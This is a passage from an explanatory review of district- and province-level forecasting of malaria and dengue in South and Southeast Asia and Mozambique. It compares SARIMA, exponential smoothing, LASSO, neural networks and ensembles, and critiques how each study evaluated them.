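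Briët and colleagues tested the naive forecast in Sri Lanka, and it was never the best method. They did not publish its score, so readers cannot tell from the tables how much the best models improved on it.

Holt-Winters is the only method with published scores for the same form in every district, so its scores can be used to estimate how much using one method everywhere would have increased the error. Seasonal Holt-Winters had a median one-month error of 0.41 across the 25 districts, compared with 0.37 for the best ARIMA-type model in each district. At four months the medians were 0.82 and 0.71. The true differences were smaller, because the ARIMA-type models were selected using the test data, which makes their errors look lower. Using one method everywhere would therefore have increased the error only a little at one month and possibly more at four.

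Some findings are too large for selection to explain. Errors grew with the forecast horizon in nearly every district. A seasonal term helped greatly in places such as Anuradhapura. The predictability of malaria also varied far more between districts than between methods, although the relative error exaggerates this where counts were low.

Briët and colleagues were more cautious in their practical advice than in their main conclusion. They suggested choosing one model for each district, or group of districts, that did well on average over several forecasting horizons, as long as accuracy didn't drop by more than a set percentage. At the time, the Anti Malaria Campaign was testing a pilot system that used a separate SARIMA model for each district, without rainfall data.

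Briët, Amerasinghe and Vounatsou (2013), in *Generalized Seasonal Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average Models for Count Data*, returned to Gampaha district with a SARIMA model built for counts, which does not need the data to follow a bell curve after a transformation. Fitted to the whole series, it had an 8% lower error than the conventional version, and it gave much more realistic ranges in the last 50 months, when there were fewer than 35 cases a month. Rainfall improved the fit to past data but not the forecasts. On the second half of the series, a simpler model without rainfall had a 5.7% lower error than the best-fitting model with rainfall.

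### Bhutan and Goa

Wangdi, Singhasivanon and colleagues (2010), in *Development of temporal modelling for forecasting and prediction of malaria infections*, also found different SARIMA models for different districts, this time in the seven districts of Bhutan where malaria occurs all year. No model differed from the most common one by more than one term. All seven had the same seasonal part, (0,1,1), and the non-seasonal part was (1,1,1) in four districts, (2,1,1) in two and (1,1,0) in Samtse. Wangdi and colleagues fitted the models on 1994 to 2006 and reported very small errors for 2007 and 2008, such as 0.7% in Sarpang. But these figures compare two-year totals, in Sarpang's case 383.3 forecast cases against 386 actual ones. If a model forecasts 30 cases every month and the count alternates between 10 and 50, the total is exactly right, but every monthly forecast is wrong by 20 and a drug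 store that stocks to the forecast each month runs short half the time.

The models' forecasts for the next two years were much further off. They predicted 595 cases in the seven districts in 2009 and 1,393 in 2010. *Malaria control in Bhutan* (Yangzom, Smith Gueye and colleagues, 2012) reports 972 locally acquired cases in the whole country in 2009 and 436 in 2010. The models therefore predicted a rise in a year when malaria fell by more than half. *An Evaluation of the National Malaria Surveillance System of Bhutan, 2006–2012* (West, Gyeltshen and colleagues, 2016) reports that health workers suspected the 2009 increase came from bed nets losing their effect, and that the programme distributed more nets early in 2010. A model that uses only past counts cannot anticipate a new distribution of nets.

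*Hybrid models combining trend and seasonality components with machine learning algorithms* (2025) compared forecasting models in the two districts of the Indian state of Goa. The ARIMA-type models had lower errors overall than the machine-learning models. SARIMA had the lowest error in both districts for 2018. For 2019, a SARIMA model with outside predictors did better in North Goa, while three ARIMA-type models had similar errors in South Goa. All three missed an unusual rise in cases in North Goa that year.

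## Thailand: dengue in 77 provinces

The mosquitoes that carry dengue travel only 100 to 400 metres, according to *Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on dengue in Brazil* (2023), so the virus moves between provinces mostly through people. Case counts in the places travellers come from might therefore improve a province's forecasts. Kiang, Santillana and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in all 77 Thai provinces, at horizons of one to six months, in *Incorporating human mobility data improves forecasts of Dengue fever in Thailand*. No model was best in every province or at every horizon, and they proposed a "mosaic" forecast that switches between models. But most of the differences they measured were too small to tell apart from chance.

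The monthly counts ran from January 2010 to December 2016 and covered dengue fever and its two severe forms, dengue haemorrhagic fever and dengue shock syndrome. Annual national totals ranged from 39,368 cases in 2014 to 145,600 in 2013. Doctors diagnosed most cases from symptoms, without a laboratory test, so the counts probably include some other fevers.

### A 42-month window

Kiang and colleagues ran a rolling-origin test with a sliding window, training each model on the 42 months before each origin. The first window took up half the series, leaving 42 forecasts per province at a horizon of one month and 37 at six months. The test therefore covered only about three and a half dengue seasons. Each training window also held three or four examples of every calendar month, which is little data for learning a seasonal pattern.

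They measured errors on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{MAE}_{\log} = \frac1n\sum\left|\ln(y_t+1)-\ln(\hat y_t+1)\right| .$$

This measure depends on ratios, so it penalizes a forecast of twice the true count about as much as a forecast of half the true count. It avoids the bias towards low forecasts that affected the Sri Lankan comparison, and large provinces do not dominate it. But it gives a lot of weight to small numbers. A forecast of 5 cases when 2 occur scores exactly as badly as a forecast of 201 when 100 occur, although only the second error would matter to a hospital.

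### Plain SARIMA, travel links and a regression on every province

The plain SARIMA models used only the province's own counts. Kiang and colleagues tried 15 forms, eight non-seasonal and seven seasonal. These had up to four autoregressive terms, up to three seasonal autoregressive terms, at most one ordinary and one seasonal difference, and no moving-average terms. The forms that reach back three years had very little data to work with, because only six months in a 42-month window can be paired with a month 36 months earlier in that window.

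The second group added counts from five other provinces to the same SARIMA forms. Kiang and colleagues chose the five that the most travellers came from, using the phone records of about 11 million subscribers between 1 August and 19 October 2017. They assigned each subscriber a daily home location, the place where the phone was used most, and counted a trip whenever it changed from one day to the next. They then scaled the trips up to the whole population. To forecast three months ahead, the model used the five provinces' counts from three months before the target month.

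The third group picked the five provinces with a gravity model, which estimates travel from population and distance:

$$Y_{ij} = k\,\frac{P_i^{\alpha}P_j^{\beta}}{D_{ij}^{\gamma}} .$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the number of people who travel from province $i$ to province $j$, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two populations, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the provinces. The best-fitting version measured distance as travel time and included economic output per person. Kiang and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the phone records, so the gravity forecasts were not independent of those records.

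The last model, a LASSO, used no travel data. It is a linear regression that predicts a province's log count from the log counts of all 77 provinces $h$ months earlier, where $h$ is the horizon. With 77 predictors and 42 months, an ordinary regression could fit the past perfectly in endlessly many ways. LASSO, short for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator, adds a charge for large coefficients:

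$$\min_\beta\ \frac1N\sum_t\Big(y_{i,t}-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j\,y_{j,t-h}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| .$$

The LASSO gives a province a non-zero coefficient only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than the penalty, so most provinces drop out. Cross-validation within the training window sets $\lambda$, which controls the size of the penalty. Each combination of province and forecast horizon has its own LASSO with its own coefficients, so the models are not pooled even though they use every province's data.

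### Accuracy at one to six months

In Bangkok, the SARIMA models with travel links had errors about 5–10% lower than plain SARIMA up to three months ahead. Beyond three months, plain SARIMA lost accuracy much faster than the others. LASSO was less accurate than the SARIMA models at short horizons, but it lost accuracy more slowly and was more accurate than them at longer horizons. Kiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the other provinces.

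These comparisons are somewhat biased towards SARIMA because the researchers, as in the Sri Lankan study, picked the best model in each group after seeing the test errors. Each SARIMA group had 15 forms to pick from, while LASSO had one.

Plain SARIMA and phone-record SARIMA had the same number of forms, so the comparison between them is fairer. For each task, meaning one province at one horizon, Kiang and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one model's errors were consistently smaller than the other's across the same months. At one to three months, phone-record SARIMA was significantly better in 3 tasks and worse in 8, with no significant difference in the other 220. At four to six months, it was significantly better in 40 and worse in 8, with no significant difference in the other 183.

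If the two kinds of model were equally good and the test used the usual 5% threshold, about 12 of 231 tasks would show a significant difference by chance. At one to three months, 11 did, so there is no sign that phone records helped at these horizons outside Bangkok. The 40 wins against 8 losses at longer horizons are harder to dismiss, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. One province can contribute three of the 40 wins, and forecasts made six months ahead in consecutive months tend to miss the same outbreak. The Wilcoxon test treats those misses as independent, so it finds significant differences too often.

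The longer horizons may matter most in practice. Thai forecasters had to discard the latest twelve weeks of data, so a forecast for next month was in effect a forecast about four months ahead, and phone records did help at that horizon. Kiang and colleagues tested on completed counts and did not account for late reports.

### Harder provinces in the north

Provinces in the north had larger errors than provinces in the south under every type of model, and the gap widened at longer forecast horizons. Kiang and colleagues suggest that migration across nearby international borders may explain the gap, since a model of Thai counts has no data on cases in neighbouring countries. The error measure may also contribute, because small misses produce large errors on a logarithmic scale when counts are close to zero. *Machine learning reveals temperature as a key predictor of dengue risk* (Suttirat,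 Chadsuthi and colleagues, 2026) found that dengue risk was lower when the previous month's minimum temperature was below about 21°C, so cool winters may push northern counts that low.

Kiang and colleagues also ranked provinces by several traits and compared how well the models did in the top and bottom tenth. Plain SARIMA did about equally well in both groups. LASSO and the SARIMA models with travel links did better in provinces with more dengue cases, larger populations and lower economic output per person. Each group had only seven or eight provinces, and Kiang and colleagues say the pattern needs more validation before anyone uses it to choose models.

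Reich, Lauer and colleagues forecast dengue haemorrhagic fever in Thai provinces every two weeks during 2014, as described in *Challenges in Real-Time Prediction of Infectious Disease* (2016). Their model combined each province's own history with recent counts from the three provinces whose dengue counts correlated most closely with its own. Its accuracy relative to a seasonal baseline varied widely between provinces. They checked population size, average cases, the strength of the season and how much seasons differed from year to year, but none of these explained the variation on its own.

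### When travel data help

Kiang and colleagues found that provinces less than 1,000 km apart had similarly correlated dengue whether or not many people travelled between them. Heavy travel was associated with higher correlation only at greater distances. For most pairs of provinces, distance therefore provides much of the same information as the phone records, which may be why gravity-model links also improved on plain SARIMA. The gravity model underestimated long trips to and from Bangkok and overestimated short ones around it.

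The provinces that send the most travellers are not necessarily the most useful predictors. *Does Bangkok have a central role in the dengue dynamics of Thailand?* (2020) found that counts in Nakhon Ratchasima, a province north-east of the capital, best predicted those in other provinces. LASSO can select such a province from the case data even if too few people travel from there to place it among the top five origins.

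Results from other countries are mixed. In *Dengue transmission dynamics prediction by combining metapopulation networks and Kalman filter algorithm* (2023), a mechanistic model linking 12 Chinese cities by population movement outperformed city-by-city forecasts in 9 to 12 of the cities, depending on what it was predicting. *Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on dengue in Brazil* cites a 2019 analysis in which rainfall predicted dengue seasonality better than a gravity model did, except across large regions.

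Phone data are also hard to get for the right years. The records in the Thai study date from after the last case count, so no forecaster could have used them at the time, and Kiang and colleagues had to assume that travel had been the same since 2010. *Modeling Intraday Aedes-human exposure dynamics enhances dengue risk prediction* (2025) found that phone records improved predictions within a single city, but it also had to pair one year of movement data with eight years of cases.

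### How the mosaic chooses a model

The mosaic is a form of per-district selection with a very short memory. For one province and one horizon it works as follows:

1. Each candidate model makes its forecast every month, and the forecaster keeps all of them.
2. When new counts arrive, the forecaster calculates each model's average error over the previous three months.
3. The model with the lowest average supplies the next forecast, and the others have no influence on it.
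4. A month later the window moves forward, and a different model may take over.

The invented errors below, on the logarithmic scale, show how this works for two models at a horizon of one month.

| Model | April | May | June | Average, April to June | July | Average, May to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SARIMA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| LASSO | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

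At the end of June, LASSO has the lower average error, so the mosaic uses it for July. LASSO's July forecast is far off, and the mosaic changes to SARIMA for August. The mosaic adapts quickly, but three errors are a small sample, and in this example it switches one month too late.

At a six-month horizon, the delay is longer. The latest three forecasts that can be checked are six to eight months old, so they may date from before the current outbreak began. Kiang and colleagues describe the scoring period only as the previous three prediction months. If they meant the three months just before the target month, the rule would have used counts that were not yet available when the forecast was made, and the mosaic's reported accuracy at long horizons would be too high.

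The mosaic was significantly better than a simple autoregression in 107 of 462 tasks, worse in 3 and indistinguishable in 352. No model predicted Bangkok's 2015 peak six months ahead, but the mosaic adjusted sooner than the autoregression and did not overshoot.

The autoregression is easy to beat, though, because it forecasts from the latest count alone and has no seasonal term. Its forecasts drift back towards the average of the training window. With a coefficient of 0.8, about a quarter of any departure from that average remains after six months. Suttirat and colleagues report that February had 3.7% of Thailand's dengue haemorrhagic fever cases over 20 years and July had 15.0%. An autoregression run in February therefore tends to forecast a below-average August, in the middle of the dengue season. Repeating last August's count would often be more accurate.

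Kiang and colleagues did not test the mosaic against a seasonal baseline, which can be hard to beat. Reich and colleagues compared the earlier Thai system's forecasts with the median count for the same two weeks over the previous ten years. Two weeks after the last usable data, their model's error was 30% below the baseline's in the median province. At 20 weeks it was 27% above, and the model still beat the baseline in only about a quarter of provinces.

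### Several models or one good one

Kiang and colleagues conclude that a mosaic of models is likely to be the most effective approach because no single model is the most accurate in every province. This doesn't follow, since even if all the models were equally good, the one with the lowest error would differ between provinces by chance. Switching models between provinces is justified only if the differences in accuracy are large and stable enough for a forecaster to identify the better model in advance.

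The models may have differed in accuracy even where they tied, because with about 40 noisy errors per task, a real improvement of 5–10% could easily go undetected. Where phone-record SARIMA differed clearly from plain SARIMA at four to six months, it was better five times out of six. This favours using it in every province at those horizons, with the orders fitted locally. Choosing a model for each province would be more accurate only if the few provinces where plain SARIMA does better could be identified in advance.

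The published comparisons do not show whether the mosaic forecasts better than one good model used everywhere. A direct test would choose a single seasonal SARIMA form on the early years, run it in all 77 provinces, and compare it with the mosaic on the later years. The mosaic would have to be enough more accurate to justify running and checking several models for every province each month. Because it selects models by their past errors, it does not need hindsight, which is an advantage over the best models in each group. Averaging the candidates' forecasts, which Kiang and colleagues did not try, would also avoid depending on a single model.

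### No smoothing, no trees

The study tested neither exponential smoothing nor tree-based models, so there is no Thai result to compare with Sri Lanka, where Holt-Winters came close to SARIMA in many districts. Leaving out moving-average terms also excluded ARIMA(0,1,1), which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, and the seasonal (0,1,1) part that suited all seven districts in Bhutan. Some provinces might have had a different or clearer best model if the grid had included these forms.

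Suttirat and colleagues have since applied boosted trees to the provinces' dengue haemorrhagic fever data from 2003 to 2022. Their model uses 54 measures of climate, land and economic conditions to label each month in each province as high or low risk, rather than to forecast counts. Its inputs include the current month's weather, which a forecaster would not have in advance. The model did better than logistic regression and two other machine-learning methods, but the study did not include SARIMA.

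On data from 2017 to 2019, the model gave a randomly chosen high-risk month a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk month 80% of the time. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, this fell to 62%. The model labelled 464 province-months as high risk that year, but only 7 of them were. Its main version used no recent case counts, so its predictions could not reflect the collapse in dengue. In a further analysis, Suttirat and colleagues added whether the province had been at high risk the month before as an input, and the predictions improved.

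## Vietnam: dengue in 20 provinces

Neither the Sri Lankan nor the Thai comparison included a neural network. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for forecasting dengue fever based on climate data*, tested four of them on dengue in 20 of Vietnam's 63 provinces. The same network had the lowest or second-lowest RMSE of the four in 18 provinces, which is strong evidence for using a single method everywhere. In a typical province the worst network's RMSE was about 1.6 times the best's, so the choice of network mattered, but using the leading network everywhere would have added little error. The networks also beat SARIMA and the other conventional methods by a large margin, but that result is harder to interpret because the networks were tuned more carefully and SARIMA used no weather data.

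The data were monthly dengue cases from 1997 to 2016, converted to rates per 100,000 people. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate model for each province on the first 17 years and tested it on the last three. In each province, they used a random forest to pick the two most useful inputs from 12 monthly measures of temperature, rainfall, humidity, evaporation and sunshine.

Five of the nine competing models were conventional: SARIMA, boosted trees, Poisson regression (a standard regression for counts) and two versions of support vector regression, which fits a line or curve and ignores errors below a set size. The other four were neural networks.

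### What an LSTM and attention do

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a series one month at a time and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each month to the next. Three "gates", which are values between 0 and 1, control the memory. The network recalculates them every month from the new data and its own last output. For a single memory value $c_t$, the update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

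The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new information $\tilde c_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the month's output $h_t$. If the old memory is 0.8, the new information 0.6, the forget gate 0.9 and the input gate 0.5, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02.

Simple exponential smoothing has the same form, with $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ in place of the two gates and the new count in place of $\tilde c_t$. Its weights are fixed over time, whereas an LSTM can learn to hold its memory steady in the dry season and overwrite it quickly once cases start to rise.

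A plain LSTM forecasts from its output for the latest month, so earlier months matter only through what the memory has kept. Attention lets the forecast draw on the output of every month in the input window. The network gives each month a score for how relevant its output is to the latest one, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{\mathrm{score}(h_t,h_s)}}{\sum_r e^{\mathrm{score}(h_t,h_r)}} .$$

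Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three months give weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. The network averages the monthly outputs with these weights and combines the result with the latest output to make the forecast.

Researchers first used attention in machine translation, where sentences can be long. Nguyen and colleagues tried input windows of 1 to 18 months and found that three months worked best, so attention had only three outputs to weigh. Their other two networks were a convolutional network (CNN), which passes small filters along the months, and a Transformer, which relies on attention alone and processes the months at once.

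### One network near the top almost everywhere

Among the nine methods, the LSTM with attention (LSTM-ATT) had an average rank of 1.60 by RMSE and 1.95 by MAE. The plain LSTM averaged 2.35 and 2.20, and the CNN 3.10 and 2.70. The Transformer came fourth, boosted trees fifth and SARIMA seventh.

LSTM-ATT had a lower RMSE than every conventional model in all 20 provinces. Nguyen and colleagues state that it also had the lowest MAE in every province, but their table has one exception in Thai Binh, where boosted trees had an MAE of 0.420 and LSTM-ATT 0.432.

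The table gives the RMSE of forecasts one month ahead, in cases per 100,000 people. The last column shows the model with the lowest MAE.

| Province | Region | LSTM-ATT | Best other network | Boosted trees | SARIMA | Lowest MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha Noi | North | 6.63 | LSTM 8.00 | 13.38 | 18.14 | LSTM-ATT |
| Hai Phong | North | 0.53 | LSTM 0.46 | 0.66 | 2.59 | LSTM |
| Quang Ninh | North | 0.96 | Transformer 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.18 | Transformer |
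| Nam Dinh | North | 0.80 | LSTM 0.78 | 1.16 | 0.93 | LSTM-ATT |
| Thai Binh | North | 0.60 | CNN 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 | LSTM |
| Quang Nam | Central | 6.70 | CNN 6.89 | 11.99 | 16.45 | LSTM |
| Quang Ngai | Central | 8.08 | Transformer 8.86 | 9.10 | 10.18 | Transformer |
| Phu Yen | Central | 9.54 | LSTM 9.19 | 16.21 | 20.63 | CNN |
| Ninh Thuan | Central | 3.96 | LSTM 5.06 | 24.83 | 9.03 | LSTM-ATT |
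| Binh Thuan | Central | 8.83 | CNN 8.26 | 10.30 | 10.12 | CNN |
| Tay Ninh | South | 3.85 | LSTM 5.12 | 9.40 | 6.60 | LSTM-ATT |
| Binh Phuoc | South | 7.47 | LSTM 6.58 | 12.57 | 21.73 | LSTM |
| An Giang | South | 3.91 | CNN 3.86 | 8.67 | 10.50 | CNN |
| Tien Giang | South | 4.10 | LSTM 4.42 | 17.61 | 13.55 | LSTM-ATT |
| Can Tho | South | 2.23 | LSTM 3.12 | 6.60 | 9.35 | LSTM-ATT |
| Tra Vinh | South | 3.89 | LSTM 4.46 | 13.63 | 10.13 | LSTM-ATT |
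| Kien Giang | South | 2.98 | LSTM 2.46 | 16.81 | 5.08 | LSTM |
| Soc Trang | South | 5.89 | CNN 3.73 | 13.91 | 42.09 | CNN |
| Bac Lieu | South | 2.65 | CNN 2.38 | 11.84 | 23.81 | CNN |
| Ca Mau | South | 4.11 | LSTM 4.49 | 20.49 | 17.74 | LSTM-ATT |

LSTM-ATT had the lowest RMSE in ten provinces, including Thai Binh, where it led by 0.001. The plain LSTM had the lowest in Hai Phong, Nam Dinh, Phu Yen, Binh Phuoc and Kien Giang, the CNN in Binh Thuan, An Giang, Soc Trang and Bac Lieu, and the Transformer in Quang Ninh. LSTM-ATT had the lowest MAE in eight provinces and led on both measures in only seven.

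A model can therefore have an excellent average rank and still be beaten in half the provinces. For a ministry, the size of the extra error matters more. Using LSTM-ATT everywhere would have given an RMSE about 7% higher, on average across provinces, than using the best model in each one. Most of the excess came from a few provinces, especially Soc Trang, where it was 58%. The 7% is an upper limit on the gain from choosing among these models, because nobody knew in advance which would be best in each province.

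SARIMA is a clearer example of how an average rank doesn't show differences between provinces. It ranked seventh overall, but it had the lowest RMSE of the five conventional models in nine provinces, more than any other conventional model. In seven provinces it was the worst of all nine models. Choosing a model for each province would have helped a ministry limited to conventional methods much more than one that could run LSTM-ATT.

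### How fair was the contest?

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of layers and the memory size separately for each LSTM and Transformer in each province. They used the software's default settings for boosted trees and the same settings in every province for support vector regression. For SARIMA, they used an automated search to find the best orders in each province.

They described only a training period and a test period, with no separate validation years for choosing the window length and network sizes. If they made these choices by comparing errors in 2014 to 2016, the networks' reported errors are too low, just as the best of 90 models looked too good in Sri Lanka.

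SARIMA was also at a disadvantage because Nguyen and colleagues did not re-estimate its coefficients during the three test years and switched off two software checks that keep the coefficients within a range where forecasts stay stable. SARIMA's RMSE of 42.1 in Soc Trang, where the other eight models scored between 3.7 and 13.9, may come from an unstable fit that a forecaster would have noticed and replaced.

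SARIMA was also the only model without weather data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would require running the same networks with and without weather. Weather is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because boosted trees, Poisson regression and support vector regression also used weather data, and all did far worse than the networks in most provinces.

The networks did surprisingly well given how little data they had. Seventeen years of monthly counts with a three-month window give about 200 training rows, while an LSTM with three inputs and 32 memory values has more than 4,500 weights to fit. Pretrained models need far less local data. Small networks can still generalise from so few rows, but their errors can change when they are retrained from different random starting weights, and the tables give only one result per model and province. The study also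 had no naive or seasonal-naive baseline, so the tables don't show how much any model improved on repeating last month's count or the count from the same month last year.

The evidence that attention helped is weak. LSTM-ATT had a lower RMSE than the plain LSTM in 14 of 20 provinces, and its typical gain was about 8%. If the two were equally good and the provinces were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

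The test years were also unusual in the south. Eight of the 20 provinces are in the Mekong Delta. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* (Areed, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,866 cases there in 2014, the lowest annual total between 2004 and 2022. The highest was 45,384, in 2007. A model that learned the usual seasonal peak from 1997 to 2013 would have forecast too many cases in 2014, while a network using only the last three months of data could adjust sooner. The models might rank differently in years with large outbreaks.

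### North, centre and south

*Scalable, open-access and multidisciplinary data integration pipeline for climate-sensitive diseases* (Dasgupta, Perez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes year-round dengue transmission in southern Vietnam and strongly seasonal, still-emerging dengue in the north. The networks' lead also differed by region.

| Region | Provinces | LSTM-ATT first by RMSE | Median RMSE of LSTM-ATT | Median RMSE of the best conventional model, as a multiple of LSTM-ATT's |
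|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Central | 5 | 3 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| South | 10 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

LSTM-ATT did best in about half the provinces in each region, so there is no sign that a different network suits the north. But in Quang Ninh, Nam Dinh and Thai Binh, SARIMA's RMSE was within 0.22 cases per 100,000 of LSTM-ATT's, even though SARIMA used no weather data. In a province of two million people, a gap of 0.22 is four or five cases a month. SARIMA did much worse in the other two northern provinces, with an RMSE of 18.1 against 6.6 for LSTM-ATT in Ha Noi and 2.6 against 0.5 in Hai Phong. The three provinces where SARIMA did well had both a strong season and low rates, so the effects of the two cannot be separated from this table. Hai Phong probably had both too, so even together they do not guarantee that SARIMA will do well.

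### Two and three months ahead, and outbreak months

Nguyen and colleagues tested only LSTM-ATT at two and three months ahead, so the study doesn't show which model is most accurate at those horizons. LSTM-ATT's accuracy fell visibly in most provinces, although often not by much. In Ha Noi they extended the test to six months, and the errors kept growing.

An outbreak month was one in which a province's rate was more than one standard deviation above its monthly mean. One month ahead, LSTM-ATT classified 99% of months correctly. Most of those months were easy to classify because 15 of the 20 provinces had no outbreak month in the test. A model that always forecast a normal month would have scored 100% in those 15 provinces.

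In the five provinces that had outbreaks, the network detected 70% of outbreak months on average. It detected all of them in Ha Noi, Quang Nam and Binh Phuoc and one of two in Phu Yen, but missed the only one in Thai Binh. It raised one false alarm in Ha Noi and one in Phu Yen. Detection got worse in Ha Noi, Quang Nam and Binh Phuoc when the network forecast two and three months ahead.

All of these forecasts used complete past data. Relying on complete data is probably less of a problem here than in Thailand, because Vietnamese facilities report dengue electronically within 24 hours, according to Areed and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues still expected larger errors in real use.

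### Forecasting systems since the study

Vietnam has run one dengue forecasting system, D-MOSS, for all 63 provinces since June 2019. It averages several statistical models that use past cases and seasonal climate forecasts, as described in *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* (Colón-González, Bastos and colleagues, 2021). *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts issued from July 2019 to September 2022 with the cases that followed. D-MOSS beat a seasonal average on almost every measure, and its advantage was largest four to six months ahead. As with LSTM-ATT, errors were larger in central and southern provinces, but so was the gain over simple baselines. D-MOSS had difficulty forecasting an unusually early outbreak in June 2022.

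Areed and colleagues compared 72 models, none of them a neural network, in 112 Mekong Delta districts. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates and for which lower is better. No single model was consistently the most accurate. An ensemble of five, with the same weights in every district, scored 3.20 for 2012 to 2016, against 3.38 for the best individual model and 12.2 for a seasonal baseline. Adjusting the weights by district did not improve the forecasts. This supports using one procedure everywhere, although that procedure averages several models.

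On new data from 2017 to 2022, the ensemble correctly classified 69% of district-months as outbreak or normal three months ahead, compared with 58% for the baseline. Its accuracy was 77% in 2017 but only 56% in 2022. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam reports over 170,000 dengue cases in 10 months, up 26% YoY* (2026), health officials and experts now see dengue moving away from clear seasonal or cyclical patterns. Results from 2014 to 2016 may therefore be a poor guide to which model would perform best today.

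A newer platform, Dengue Advanced Readiness Tools (DART), also uses machine learning. OUCRU (2026), the University of Oxford's clinical research unit in Vietnam, described it in June 2026. DART forecasts weekly dengue cases 1 to 12 weeks ahead from case reports, weather and population data, and gives a range, such as 400 to 650 cases, instead of a single number. So far it produces forecasts for Ho Chi Minh City, as a whole or by district.

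OUCRU does not name the machine-learning model, explain how the team chose it or give accuracy figures. Dasgupta and colleagues, who built DART's data pipeline, let users choose the forecasting model. They demonstrate the pipeline on synthetic dengue data with SARIMAX, a SARIMA model with outside predictors. This shows that the software runs, but not how well it forecasts. They suggest that later versions could select different models for different regions and times of year. The pipeline does not yet correct for late or missing reports.

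Vietnam abolished its districts in 2025, and the DART team now plans to forecast for communes, which are smaller. Phạm Quang Thái, a senior disease-control official at the National Institute of Hygiene and Epidemiology, said recognised scientific bodies should formally validate tools like DART before the government adopts them.

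## Mozambique: malaria and diarrhoeal disease in 11 provinces

The comparison in Mozambique was fairer than the one in Vietnam, where the neural networks were tuned more carefully. Yaari, Galanti and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health*, took one method of each kind, retrained all three every week on the same routine data, and found them about equally accurate on average. A weighted average of the three did best. The study did not include ARIMA, so exponential smoothing was its only classical method.

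### Correcting for districts that did not report

The data came from SIS-MA, the national health information system, which runs on DHIS2 and collects reports from more than 150 districts. Yaari and colleagues used 365 weeks of data, from January 2016 to December 2022. Over that period the country averaged 7.6 million malaria cases and 600,000 cases of diarrhoeal disease a year. A rapid test or a blood slide confirmed each malaria case. Clinics identified diarrhoeal disease by symptoms, so those counts include many infections, from rotavirus to cholera.

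Earlier published models for Mozambique typically covered single districts, as *Malaria Temporal Variation and Modelling Using Time-Series in Sussundenga District, Mozambique* did for a rural district on the Zimbabwean border. Yaari and colleagues instead summed the district reports to the country's 11 provinces. Such a sum is too low in any week when a district sends nothing, so they adjusted each province's weekly rate for coverage, the share of its people who live in districts that reported:

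$$\text{rate per 100,000} = 100{,}000 \times \frac{\text{reported cases}}{\text{province population}\times\text{coverage}} .$$

Suppose a province of one million people has three districts. In one week, District A (500,000 people) has 1,000 cases, District B (300,000 people) has 900 and District C (200,000 people) has 100. The province's true rate is 200 cases per 100,000 people.

| Districts that reported | Reported cases | Coverage | Rate without correction | Rate with correction |
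|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2,000 | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| A and C | 1,100 | 70% | 110 | 157 |
| A and B | 1,900 | 80% | 190 | 238 |

The correction assumes that the missing districts have the same rate as the others. When B is missing, the correction recovers about half of the shortfall, because B's rate is higher than the rest of the province's. When C is missing, the corrected rate is further from the truth than the uncorrected one, because C has little malaria. The correction also counts a district as covered even if half its clinics send no report.

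Errors of this kind matter most where the same districts do not report for a long time. In Cabo Delgado, in the far north, an armed insurgency stopped 20% of districts from reporting during 2020 and 2021. If malaria in those districts differed from malaria in the rest of the province, the corrected series contains a jump that was not caused by a change in transmission.

### Three models and a baseline

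Yaari and colleagues chose the three models partly because they train quickly and can forecast ranges as well as single numbers. All three came from Darts, a free Python library. The exponential smoothing model was Holt-Winters, and another was LightGBM, a widely used version of boosted trees.

The third, N-HiTS, is a neural network that passes the recent counts through a chain of small networks. The first takes a heavily averaged version of the counts and forecasts their slow movements. Later ones take less averaged versions of what the earlier ones left unexplained, and the model adds all the forecasts together.

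Exponential smoothing was fitted to each province separately, while LightGBM and N-HiTS were each trained on all 11 provinces together. Pooling helps with short series, but malaria peaks at the beginning of February in Niassa, Maputo province and Maputo City, and in the middle of May in Sofala and Gaza. A pooled model that applied one seasonal calendar to the whole country would be wrong by three months in some provinces.

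The rolling-origin test began in July 2018, after two and a half years of training data. Each week, Yaari and colleagues added the new observation, retrained every model and forecast the following 16 weeks. They scored the forecasts for 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks ahead over the remaining four and a half years. At the start, exponential smoothing had only two or three observations of each calendar week to estimate the seasonal pattern.

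The baseline was the average count for the same week in the previous two years. Yaari and colleagues tried several window lengths and kept the most accurate, which gave the baseline a slight hindsight advantage. They chose this baseline because Mozambican health officials can already produce it.

### Equal on average, better combined

All three models beat the baseline at two, four and eight weeks for both diseases, and matched or beat it at 16 weeks. N-HiTS matched the others on single-number forecasts, but its malaria ranges were too narrow, so actual counts often fell outside them and its WIS was worse.

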